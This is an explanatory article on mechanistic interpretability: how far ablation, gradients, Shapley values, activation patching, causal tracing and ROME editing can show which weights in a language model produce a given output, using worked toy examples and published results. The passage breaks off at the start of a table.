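# Which weights in a language model are responsible for which outputs, and whether features can tell us

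## What weights do, and what it would mean for them to be responsible

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next piece. Almost all current ones are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. What a transformer computes depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are millions to trillions of numbers that training adjusts and then leaves fixed. Nobody can yet say in general which weights produce a particular output. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, has approached this problem mostly indirectly, with tools that describe the intermediate numbers a model produces while it runs. It is unclear how much those descriptions reveal about the weights.

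If developers knew which weights were responsible for which outputs, they could correct an outdated fact by changing a few weights and leave the rest of the model alone. Models also memorise personal details from their training text, and Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) note in *LACUNA* that filtering the text and training again costs too much to be practical. Erasing such details for good means finding the weights that store them. Dangerous knowledge is harder to remove. According to *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), removal methods alter weights that general ability also relies on, and ordinary further training on unrelated data can bring the knowledge back. Developers would also like to inspect a model for hidden or unintended behaviour, which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) call a key challenge for safe deployment in *AuditBench*. Behavioural tests cover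 only the inputs that someone thought to try, but the weights shape the model's response to every input, so inspecting them could in principle reveal behaviour that the tests miss.

### The parts of a transformer

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in an embedding matrix. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. It may have a few hundred entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and layers affect one another only through what they add to it. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix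 of weights, and writes to it by multiplying a result by another matrix and adding the product to the stream. Multiplying one layer's writing weights by a later layer's reading weights gives a "virtual weight", the strength of the direct connection between the two layers.

Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron"). The attention block moves information between token positions. It consists of several heads that work side by side, each with four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine where a head looks. The head multiplies the stream at the current position *i* by the query matrix to get a query, and the stream at every position *j* up to and including *i* by the key matrix to get a key. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by the square root of the head's dimension, and turns the results into positive fractions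 a(i, j) that sum to one. The value matrix V and the output matrix O determine what the head copies:

head output at position i = sum over j of a(i, j) · x(j) V O

where x(j) is the residual stream at position *j*.

This division of labour can make a head raise the scores of wrong words along with the right ones. Suppose a single head in a one-layer model raises the score of "mind" after "keep … in" and the score of "bay" after "keep … at". In both cases it attends to "keep", and the value and output matrices act on "keep" alone, whichever later word the head is attending from. So the head must also raise the score of "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues consider this probably a good tradeoff for the model overall, but also a kind of bug.

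An MLP block works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron has a vector *r* of reading weights and a vector *w* of writing weights. The neuron computes an activation n = g(x · r), where *g* is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and then adds n · w to the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes *r* as a pattern detector and *w* as the value the neuron writes when it detects the pattern. In many recent models, each neuron has a second reading vector that acts as a gate, but it still reads from the stream and writes to it.

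After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by an unembedding matrix U. The result is one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Since the stream is a running sum, the logits are a sum too, if one leaves aside the rescaling steps (normalisation) between blocks:

logits = (embedding + all attention-head outputs + all MLP outputs) · U

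### Why dependence is too weak a test

Weights are the same on every input. The residual stream, the queries and keys, the neuron outputs and the fractions a(i, j) change from one input to the next, so they are called activations. Papers often call the fractions "attention weights", even though they are activations in this sense. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah compares the weights to a compiled program and the activations to the contents of memory while the program runs.

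Changing any one weight slightly usually shifts the logits a little, because the component that uses the weight adds its output to the residual stream, and every later component reads the altered stream. In some cases the change has no effect. A ReLU neuron with a negative input outputs exactly zero, and weights may read from directions orthogonal to the current activations, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) points out. Mixture-of-experts models also send each token through only some of their MLP weights. Even so, almost any output depends on a very large part of the model. Listing the several billion weights involved would be accurate but useless, so "responsible" needs a stricter definition.

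A single weight may be the wrong thing to ask about. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing any output. This would change the individual entries in those matrices but preserve the relations between whole vectors, such as the angle between one neuron's writing weights and another's reading weights. In practice, then, "which weights" tends to mean which neurons, heads or other pieces of a matrix.

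A stricter sense of responsibility rests on the intuition that a model does not need everything its weights encode for every prompt. The weights may encode that Paris is the capital of France, but removing that knowledge should do no harm on a prompt about the colour of the sky, as Goodfire's *Paper Summary* explains in presenting work by Bushnaq and colleagues at the company. Ablation means removing a piece of a model, or replacing it with a baseline value, to see what changes. But "what does this weight do?" covers at least three different questions, and ablation on one prompt bears on only one of them.

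### Three questions and one small example

In an invented example, a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and "Lyon" is the only serious alternative. Neuron A fires on questions about the French capital and adds 4 to the logit of "Paris". Neuron B fires on any text about France and also adds 4 to that logit. Other parts of the model add 3 to the logit of "Lyon". The logits are therefore 8 and 3, which gives "Paris" a probability of about 99%. A third neuron, C, does not fire on this prompt.

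*Which weights matter to this output on this input* depends on what one counts as the output, even before one chooses a method. Removing either A or B alone leaves "Paris" ahead by 4 to 3, but removing both makes the model answer "Lyon". If the output is the word the model produces, neither neuron matters alone. If the output is the probability of "Paris", each matters a good deal, because removing either one lowers it to about 73%.

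*What does a weight do across all inputs?* B's writing weights also make "Paris" more likely in recipes, train timetables and histories of the French Revolution, which sometimes improves the prediction and sometimes doesn't. Studying only the prompt about the capital would not show this.

*Which weights should one change to get a different output?* C is a good candidate, even though it had no part in the original answer. If we set its reading weights so that it fires on the prompt and its writing weights so that it adds 9 to "Lyon", "Lyon" wins by 12 to 8. Deleting A and B would also work, but would also remove B's contribution to every other text about France. The gap between explaining an output and controlling it also appears outside invented cases. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that identifying a mechanism and confirming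 its causal role does not automatically give reliable control over the behaviour.

The case of A and B is an old puzzle in the theory of causation. On the simplest account, one thing causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, test this on elections. If a candidate wins 6–5, every supporter's vote was decisive. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single vote was, and the simple account finds no cause at all. Their remedy is a degree of responsibility, 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome hangs on the vote in question. A voter in the 6–5 election has degree 1. In the 11–0 election five others would have to switch first, so each voter has degree 1/6. Neurons A and B would each have degree 1/2 for the word "Paris". (Responsibility in this sense is purely causal,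 and intentions do not enter into it.)

Degrees of responsibility can add up to more than one, so they are not shares of the credit. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives the example of two voters who control blocks of eight and three votes and back the same candidate. The first has degree 1 and the second 1/2, for a total of 1.5.

An ablation test would also mislead if removing one component activated a backup that produced the same output. Chockler and Halpern borrow a story with the same structure, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so removing her throw doesn't change the result, even though her rock is the one that broke it. To identify the cause in such cases, one has to look at what actually happened along the way as well as at the result.

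The opposite of a redundant pair is a cancelling pair, in which, for example, one component adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it. Bushnaq and colleagues count both as causally important, because they require every set of components that contains the important ones to be enough to produce the output. A laxer rule, which only checks the result of removing all the components it treats as unimportant at once, could count both as unimportant. The stricter rule seems right for cancelling pairs. For a redundant pair like A and B, it requires at least one to count as important if the output is the word, but it does not determine which.

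No independent record exists of where an ordinary trained model stores a piece of knowledge, so researchers cannot look up whether a proposed answer is correct. Boglioni and colleagues argue that scoring attribution methods against a reference answer produced by another such method would be circular, because the score would measure only how far the methods agree.

### Neurons with several meanings

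So far, neurons A and B have each had a single function. Many real neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The standard example, from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), is a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Polysemantic neurons make weights harder to interpret. If a neuron that responds to five things connects to another that responds to five things, the single weight between them applies to all 25 pairs at once, so its value can't be tailored to any one pair.

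The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Features here are properties of the input that the network represents as directions in activation space. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another. But *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*, and a network can use these extra directions.

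Representing more features than there are dimensions causes interference. If five features lie in a plane, arranged like the corners of a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and a reading along one direction picks up about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) of a neighbouring feature's activity. If features are sparse, meaning that each is active on few inputs, two of them are seldom active together, and a function such as ReLU can filter out small amounts of noise. For sparse features, the extra capacity may well be worth the interference. Space is certainly tight in a transformer. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the residual stream has to carry the output of about a hundred times as many neurons as it has dimensions.

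The nonlinear function in an MLP acts on each neuron separately, which works against superposition by somewhat encouraging features to line up with individual neurons. The residual stream has no such preferred directions. Researchers disagree about how much superposition there is in the MLP blocks of language models, and Barez and colleagues cite recent work that finds neurons there more interpretable than the usual account implies.

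Olah argues that weights are hard to interpret on their own, and this argument has guided much of the field. A weight specifies how one activation affects another, so its meaning depends on what those two activations stand for, much as a programmer learns little from the statement y = x + 5 without knowing what *x* and *y* are. Because neurons are often muddled, researchers looked for better units. They commonly train a second model on recorded activations and use the units it learns, each meant to stand for one concept or one step of computation. "Feature" now often refers to these learned units. Olah hopes that once the features are clean, one can think of each weight independently, as a connection between two of them.

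The second model learns from what the weights produce. Bushnaq and colleagues object that the simpler functions it uses have a different mathematical form from the original network, so its account is hard to relate back to the weights.

The same gap appears in uses of the word "circuit", which means a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour. For Olah and colleagues, the components are neurons or directions and the connections are the network's own weights, so finding a circuit means finding weights. The survey by Barez and colleagues uses a looser definition, in which components may be whole attention heads, whole MLP layers or learned features, and a connection represents information flowing between them. Some of these circuits describe a capability across a set of prompts, and others trace the model's processing of a single prompt. Both kinds can show accurately where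 information went without identifying the weights responsible.

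## Measuring how much a weight matters to an output

The most direct test of a weight is to set it to zero, run the model again and compare the outputs. One way to compare them uses the cross-entropy loss L, the average of −log p(t), where p(t) is the probability the model gave to the token *t* that actually came next. The effect of removing weight *i* is then

ΔL = L(w with wᵢ = 0) − L(w)

The other common measure is the KL divergence, which compares all the probabilities before the change (p) with those after it (q) and makes no reference to the correct token:

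KL = sum over tokens t of p(t) · log( p(t) / q(t) )

The KL divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. It can disagree with ΔL, the change in loss. If a weight helps the model's predictions on half of a text and harms them on the other half, ΔL over the whole text may be close to zero, but the KL divergence is positive on both halves.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) applied both measures to single MLP weights in four small transformers. The changes in average loss ranged from more than 0.001 to less than 0.000001, and the smallest can't be distinguished from measurement noise. A weight with a tiny average effect may still matter a great deal on a few rare tokens.

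Ablation takes a lot of compute at this scale because each weight needs its own run over the test text. A model with a billion weights needs a billion runs. Zero also may not be a neutral baseline, because setting a weight to zero cuts a connection that was in place while training adjusted every other weight. If the weight reads from an activation that is large on almost every input, it acts partly as a constant offset, and the ablation score includes the damage from losing that offset.

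### Estimating the effect without removing anything

The gradient ∂y/∂wᵢ is the rate at which an output *y* changes as the weight changes. Here *y* could be a logit, or the difference between the logits of "Paris" and "Lyon". If that rate stayed the same all the way down to zero, the effect of removal would be

y(w) − y(w with wᵢ = 0) ≈ wᵢ · ∂y/∂wᵢ

One forward run and one backward pass, as in training, give this estimate for every weight at once. Together they take about as much compute as three forward runs. But the estimate depends only on the slope at the weight's current value, which can be misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though setting *x* to zero would lower the function from 1 to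 0.

Curvature can improve the estimate. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), wanted to delete unneeded weights from a network that read handwritten digits. They approximated the change in its training error E as

ΔE ≈ − Σ gᵢwᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢwᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ (for i ≠ j)

where the sums run over the deleted weights, *g* stands for the slopes and *h* for the second derivatives. At the end of training the slopes are close to zero, so they dropped the first term. They also dropped the last one, because even a network of 2,600 weights has about 6.5 million second derivatives. This left a score of ½hᵢᵢwᵢ² for each weight, at about the cost of a gradient. The predictions were good until they had deleted about 800 weights, or 30% of the network. After that the real error rose faster than predicted, partly because of the missing terms for pairs of weights. Hassibi and Stork (1992),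 in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept all the second derivatives and found that the simpler method often removed the wrong weights.

Optimal Brain Damage scores a weight's importance to the whole training set. On a single prompt the slopes of the error are usually not zero, so one can't just drop them. The KL divergence avoids this problem. It has its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, so its slope there is zero on any prompt and the leading term is the curvature:

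KL ≈ ½ Fᵢwᵢ²

Fᵢ is the Fisher information, the average of (∂ log p(t)/∂wᵢ)² over tokens *t* drawn from the model's own predictions. Estimating it takes a backward pass for each sampled token. Like the gradient, it describes only the effects of small changes to the current weights, so it may not predict the effect of setting a large weight to zero.

### Two weights that share the work

Problems arise even with two weights. Suppose that a tiny network has two inputs, both equal to 1, and two weights, also both equal to 1. In the redundant case, either weight is enough to produce the output:

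y = 1 − ReLU(1 − w₁ − w₂)

In the joint case, the output needs both:

y = ReLU(w₁ + w₂ − 1)

In each case *y* is 1 with both weights in place and 0 with both removed.

| Measure | Redundant case | Joint case |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in y from removing one weight | 0 | 1 |
| Drop in y from removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient × weight, for each weight | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value, for each weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
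| Integrated gradients, for each weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Degree of responsibility for y = 1, for each weight | 1/2 | 1 |

In the redundant case, single ablations and gradients both give zero. Second derivatives don't help, because the function is flat around the current weights. A third weight with no connection to *y* would get the same scores. In the joint case, the separate effects add up to 2, even though ablating both weights together lowers *y* by only 1.

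Shapley values, which come from game theory, do add up. One starts with every weight at zero, restores the weights one at a time, and records how much each changes the output. The Shapley value is a weight's average contribution over all possible orders. With two weights there are two orders:

φ₁ = ½ [y(w₁, 0) − y(0, 0)] + ½ [y(w₁, w₂) − y(0, w₂)]

In the redundant case, where either weight alone is enough to produce the output, the first weight added gets all the credit. In the joint case, where both weights are needed, the second one added gets it all. Averaging over the two orders gives each weight a credit of 0.5 in both cases.

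Integrated gradients reach the same numbers by another route. Sundararajan and colleagues designed the method to divide credit among a network's inputs, but it works for weights too if one moves all of them together from zero to their trained values and adds up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = wᵢ · ∫ ∂y/∂wᵢ (at weights αw) dα, for α from 0 to 1

In the redundant case, the gradient is 1 until both weights reach 0.5, and 0 after that. In the joint case, it is 0 until that point and 1 afterward. The integral of the gradient is 0.5 in both cases.

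Integrated gradients take much less computation than exact Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues estimate that they need between 20 and 300 evaluations of the gradient, whereas exact Shapley values for *n* weights involve n! orders, each of which takes *n* runs. The two methods don't always agree. If the output is the smaller of two numbers, 1 and 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first and Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective", but they prove that integrated gradients are the only method of their kind that treats interchangeable variables alike. However, results like this one fix the class of methods and the path in advance, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out.

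For weights, the zero baseline is also rather strange. A transformer with every weight at zero gives all tokens the same probability, so the scores divide up the difference between the trained model's output and a uniform distribution. The models on the path between the two have scaled-down weights that were never trained, and their behaviour may mean little.

An equal split is reasonable as bookkeeping, since the two weights play identical roles, but it doesn't explain how they produce the output. Removing either weight changes *y* in the joint case, while both must be removed in the redundant case, yet the scores are 0.5 in each. The two cases differ in the interaction between the weights, which is the effect of removing both minus the sum of their separate effects. It is +1 in the redundant case and −1 in the joint case.

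Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility also distinguishes the cases. It is 1/2 in the redundant case, as it was for neurons A and B, and 1 in the joint case, where each weight is decisive. They connect the measure to fault tolerance. If each component has degree 1/3, the system can survive the failure of any two, so a low degree can be a sign of good backups. The measure applies only to yes-or-no outcomes, such as "the model says Paris". Chockler and Halpern also prove that computing it is in general at least as hard as solving NP-complete problems, for which no efficient method is known. This makes it more useful for defining responsibility in a large network than for measuring it.

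### Replacing activations

Researchers usually test a larger component, such as an attention head or an MLP layer, by replacing its activations rather than changing its weights. They may replace the activations with zero, their average over many texts, or their values on another text chosen at random. In activation patching, researchers choose the other text deliberately. For example, they could record a head's output on "The capital of Germany is" and insert it while the model processes "The capital of France is". If the model then answers "Berlin", the head was carrying information about the country.

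Patching uses the other prompt as its baseline, which excludes whatever the two prompts have in common. This makes it better than zero-ablation at explaining why the model gave one answer and not another. It takes one run to record the activations and one more for each component tested. That is practical for a few hundred heads, but Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, judged it intractable for the millions of connections in a 14-billion-parameter model over thousands of tokens. Patching also doesn't work on weights, because they are the same in both runs. It can show that a head's output made the difference, but not which weights in that head or in earlier layers were responsible.

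The choice of replacement can change the result considerably. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the usual replacements on one scale. They pair a prompt with a counterpart that has the opposite answer, such as a true statement and a false one that differs in a single detail. A component's normal activation counts as +1, its activation on the counterpart as −1, and the midpoint as 0. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to zero puts it at −1.5, which is beyond its value for the false statement, so this does more than remove the neuron's signal about truth. If the neuron's average over many texts is 2, replacing its activation with that average puts it at −0.5. Researchers could describe either replacement as "removing" the neuron, even though the two put it at quite different points on the scale.

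### When other components make up for the loss

Real language models have redundancy too, and some of it appears only when part of the model is disabled. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that ablating one attention layer caused another layer to compensate. This was surprising because the model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious explanation for the backups.

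The standard example is a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The circuit handles sentences like "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads do much of the copying of that name to the output. But *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing those eight along with the first three does 1.9 times as much damage as one would expect from the separate effects.

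Gong and colleagues also prove a general version of the problem in the redundant toy case. A fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant component, so no score based on these measurements of the intact model can tell them apart. They instead remove the main heads first, then measure how much the effect of ablating each remaining head has grown. On the GPT-2 circuit, this ranks a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when they first removed other sets of three heads that caused similar damage, so the user has to know which heads to remove.

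It is less clear that compensating components are really backups. Ahmad and colleagues argue that many of them are counterweights, which push against a signal all the time and push less when the signal weakens. They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. As the experimenters varied the dose λ to these neurons between +1 and −1, the contribution of a later unit closely followed a straight line:

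contribution = own term + γ · λ

A negative slope γ means the unit works against the signal. Of 81 later units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between, whereas we would expect a bend if a backup switched on only after a certain amount of damage. Slopes tended to be steeper for units whose reading weights lined up better with the core neurons' writing weights, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82.

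These findings don't rule out backups. A unit with a negative slope can contribute nothing to the intact model's answer if its own term cancels the slope at λ = +1, and would then look exactly like a dormant backup. Ahmad and colleagues also chose units whose writing weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights among other units could differ.

Normalisation accounts for another part of self-repair. Removing a component often makes the residual stream smaller, and the last normalisation step then scales up what remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examined the tokens on which a head had its largest direct effects. Zero-ablating the head caused this scaling up on all of them, but replacing its output with a value from another text caused it on only 91%. So part of the apparent repair depends on which value replaces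 the head's output.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured these contributions separately on the same kind of sentence about names. They start from the direct contribution of the removed heads to the logit gap and subtract whatever the rest of the model restores:

harm at the output = lost contribution − weaker suppression − response of other components − change in normalisation

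In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, removing ten heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Heads that normally suppress the predicted name supplied 0.32 of this by suppressing it less, and other components supplied 0.51. The 0.51 is a net change, so it doesn't show whether those components had been inactive or had been working against that name.

Gupta and colleagues then compared six models of the Pythia family, all trained on the same data in the same order. After losing 0.5 logits, the 410-million-parameter model restored about 0.55, slightly more than it had lost, while the 12-billion-parameter model restored only about 0.12. At least for this circuit, ablation scores therefore understate the heads' contribution much more in small models than in large ones. Self-repair also occurs when the weights are damaged but still present. When the researchers rounded the weights of ten heads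 in the smaller model to four bits, with a deliberately poor method, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits but the output gap fell by only 0.54.

### Weights that every output needs

A few weights, by contrast, have enormous ablation scores. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that removing a single weight could raise a model's perplexity about a thousandfold and reduce its accuracy to chance. (Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.) *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that switching off three of the more than 1.1 billion neurons in a 72-billion-parameter model caused it to collapse completely, and that the search for these neurons found the same ones whatever text it used.

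Apple's *The Super Weight*, which summarizes research by Yu and colleagues, describes how such a weight works. It is one of the writing weights of an early MLP block and produces a huge activation, which persists through the later layers at the same size and position whatever the prompt. One effect of removing the weight is that stopwords, common words such as "the" and "and", become far more likely and meaningful words less likely. Size alone doesn't identify these weights, since removing thousands of others, some of them larger, does little harm.

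Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the known super weights of OLMo-1B, a small open model, which raised its perplexity 3,663-fold. Nine weight positions produced the largest activation spikes on all 1,000 texts they tried. Removing the largest weights in five other models had no measurable effect. They conclude that super weights are not universal, though a search by size could also have missed them. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, instead used activation spikes to search mixture-of-experts models. Only Qwen3-MoE stopped producing coherent text after the suspected super weights were removed.

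Deleting a super weight would presumably ruin the answer "Paris" to the question about France, but it would also ruin the answers about Germany and Japan, so the weight doesn't explain why the model said "Paris" rather than "Lyon". To find which weights are specific to an answer, one can compare each weight's effect on that prompt with its effect on unrelated prompts. Activation patching makes a similar comparison by swapping activations between prompts. The huge activation is about the same for France and Germany, so swapping it should change very little.

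An indispensable weight isn't necessarily a good one to adjust, so a high importance score is a poor guide to where to make changes. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 to 8,192 largest weights of OLMo-1B and froze the rest. The model's accuracy on four-choice science questions fell from 61% to about 25%, which is chance. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the MLP writing matrices instead raised accuracy to 64%. The sets of large weights included many more than the two super weights that Apple lists for this model, so the failure may not be due to super weights alone.

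Some behaviours, such as generating harmful content, are broader than a single answer but narrower than everything the model does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim cite 2026 work which found that harmful generation depends on a small set of weights.

### How much of a model one prediction needs

Another approach is to measure how small a part of the model is enough for a given prediction, rather than scoring components one at a time. Kervadec and colleagues did this for ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on several thousand short passages from Wikipedia. They treated each model as a graph whose edges carry vectors, such as what a single attention head moves from one token position to another, or what an MLP layer adds at one position. Starting from the final position, they repeatedly added the edge that carried the largest vector relative to its neighbours. They then set all the other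 edges to zero and compared the resulting predictions with the full model's.

About 0.1% of the edges were enough to recover the most likely next token. Using 1% recovered the tokens that make up the top 40 to 60% of the probability, and going further took roughly ten times as many edges. Less certain predictions and rare words tended to need more edges, though the correlations were modest. Choosing edges by size is a heuristic, so smaller sufficient sets may exist. The removed edges were also set to zero, which has the drawbacks already described.

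The 0.1% is a share of the edges, not of the weights. More than 99% of the edges belong to attention heads, because each head has a separate edge for every pair of positions. In Kervadec and colleagues' example of a 100-token input to a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, the graph has about 5 million edges, so 0.1% is about 5,000. If a fifth of these are MLP edges, as they found at this size, the set includes about 1,000 of the graph's roughly 3,100 MLP edges. Each MLP edge represents a whole MLP layer applied to one token, with all the layer's weights available, so a tiny share of the edges could involve a large share of the model's weights.

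The small cores for different inputs also overlapped. For a typical pair of passages, about half of the components that appeared in either core appeared in both. These shared components may be necessary for the prediction, but like super weights, they can't by themselves explain why two prompts get different answers.

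## Locating facts in the weights and editing them

Facts are a convenient test case for finding the weights behind an answer. The prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" has one right completion, "Seattle", which depends almost entirely on the name at the start. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to find where a model stores such facts and change them there. The edits worked, but later experiments showed that the location identified in the paper explained very little of their success.

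### Causal tracing

Their method for locating facts, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. It runs the model on the same prompt in three ways:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers record every activation and the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model loses track of what the prompt is about. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), this lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.
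3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but one activation, at one layer and one token position, gets its clean value back. The later layers then run as usual.

The score of that activation is the probability it recovers:

indirect effect = p(Seattle, noise with one activation restored) − p(Seattle, noise)

Repeating the third run for every layer and position gives a map of where the information about the fact passes through the model.

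Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one residual stream vector at the last token of the subject ("Needle") recovered up to 8.7 points, peaking at layer 15 of 48. Restoring vectors just before the prediction also had a large effect, as expected, because the answer has to be there by then. At the last subject token, restoring the outputs of MLP blocks recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring those of attention blocks recovered only 1.6.

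The residual stream contains everything that earlier layers wrote, so a high score for one of its vectors doesn't identify which layer produced the effect. Meng and colleagues therefore froze the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values and restored the vectors again. Vectors in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers mostly kept it. Freezing the attention outputs made no such difference. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve what the model has stored about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies it to the end of the prompt.

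Tracing measures whether restoring an activation is enough to recover the answer, not whether the answer depends on it, so two layers that carry the fact redundantly can both score highly. The results are also coarse, because researchers usually restore the MLP outputs of several neighbouring layers together, sometimes as many as ten. Since tracing works on activations, linking its results to the weights requires a further argument.

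### Writing a new fact into a matrix

Meng and colleagues made that argument by editing weights with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes the writing matrix *W* of a single MLP block. The block's output is *Wk*, where *k* is the list of its neurons' activations and the columns of *W* are the neurons' writing weights. The researchers treat *W* as a memory in which *k* is a key that identifies the subject and *Wk* is the value, or what the model has stored about that subject.

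Suppose we want the model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris. ROME first finds the key k\* by running the model on about 50 short random texts followed by the subject, and averaging the neuron activations at the last subject token. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when the block outputs it at that token. Attention only looks backwards, so at "Needle" the model has no information yet about what the prompt will ask. The new value therefore has to preserve everything else about the Space Needle, and the search includes a penalty for changing the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a". The last step changes the matrix so that the key retrieves the new value:

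W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ k\*)

Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key *k*, the output shifts by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, which is small if the two keys have little in common. The matrix C, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text, describes how keys usually vary. Its inverse gives less weight to directions that many keys share, so editing a fact about one landmark has a limited effect on another that resembles it only in general ways. Of all the changes that make k\* retrieve v\*, this one gives the smallest squared error on the existing pairs of keys and values.

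The matrix that ROME adds to W has rank one, meaning it is a column multiplied by a row, but it changes nearly every entry of W, about 10 million numbers in GPT-2 XL. So if ROME locates a fact, the location is a direction within a matrix rather than a short list of weights. An alternative from the same period, "knowledge neurons", was to look for individual neurons that express a fact and test them by raising or lowering their activations. MEMIT, ROME's successor, spreads its update over several layers so that it can write many facts at once.

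On a standard test with 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after a ROME edit. Ordinary training of one layer on the new answer reached 99.6%, so getting the model to repeat a new fact is easy. It is harder to make the fact hold under rephrasing without changing the model's answers about similar subjects. Meng and colleagues report that ROME did both on CounterFact, a more difficult set of false statements, while other methods fell short on one or the other. They took this as support for their account of where the model stores facts.

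### Edits work where tracing finds nothing

ROME edits the same layer for every fact, a choice based on tracing results averaged over many facts. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, it edits layer 6. But when Hase and colleagues traced facts one at a time, the tracing effect for many of them peaked in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing layer 6 should work less well for those facts.

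They tested this on 652 CounterFact statements that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact they edited one of nine layers at a time, and compared the result with the share of the lost probability that restoring the MLP outputs around that layer had recovered. They measured the success of an edit by

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

where *p* is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means that the edit succeeded completely.

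At layer 6 the correlation between the two measures was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse on facts that tracing located there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to predict the rewrite score. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variance, and the tracing effect alone for 1.6%. Together they accounted for 94.8%. The results were similar with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and with a method that locates facts by setting activations to zero.

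Part of this may be a ceiling effect. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation within a layer for tracing to predict. Other experiments in the same work make it unlikely that this is the whole story. Hase and colleagues tried four further editing problems, each closer in some respect to what tracing does. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the five problems are:

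| Problem | Prompt | Aim of the edit |
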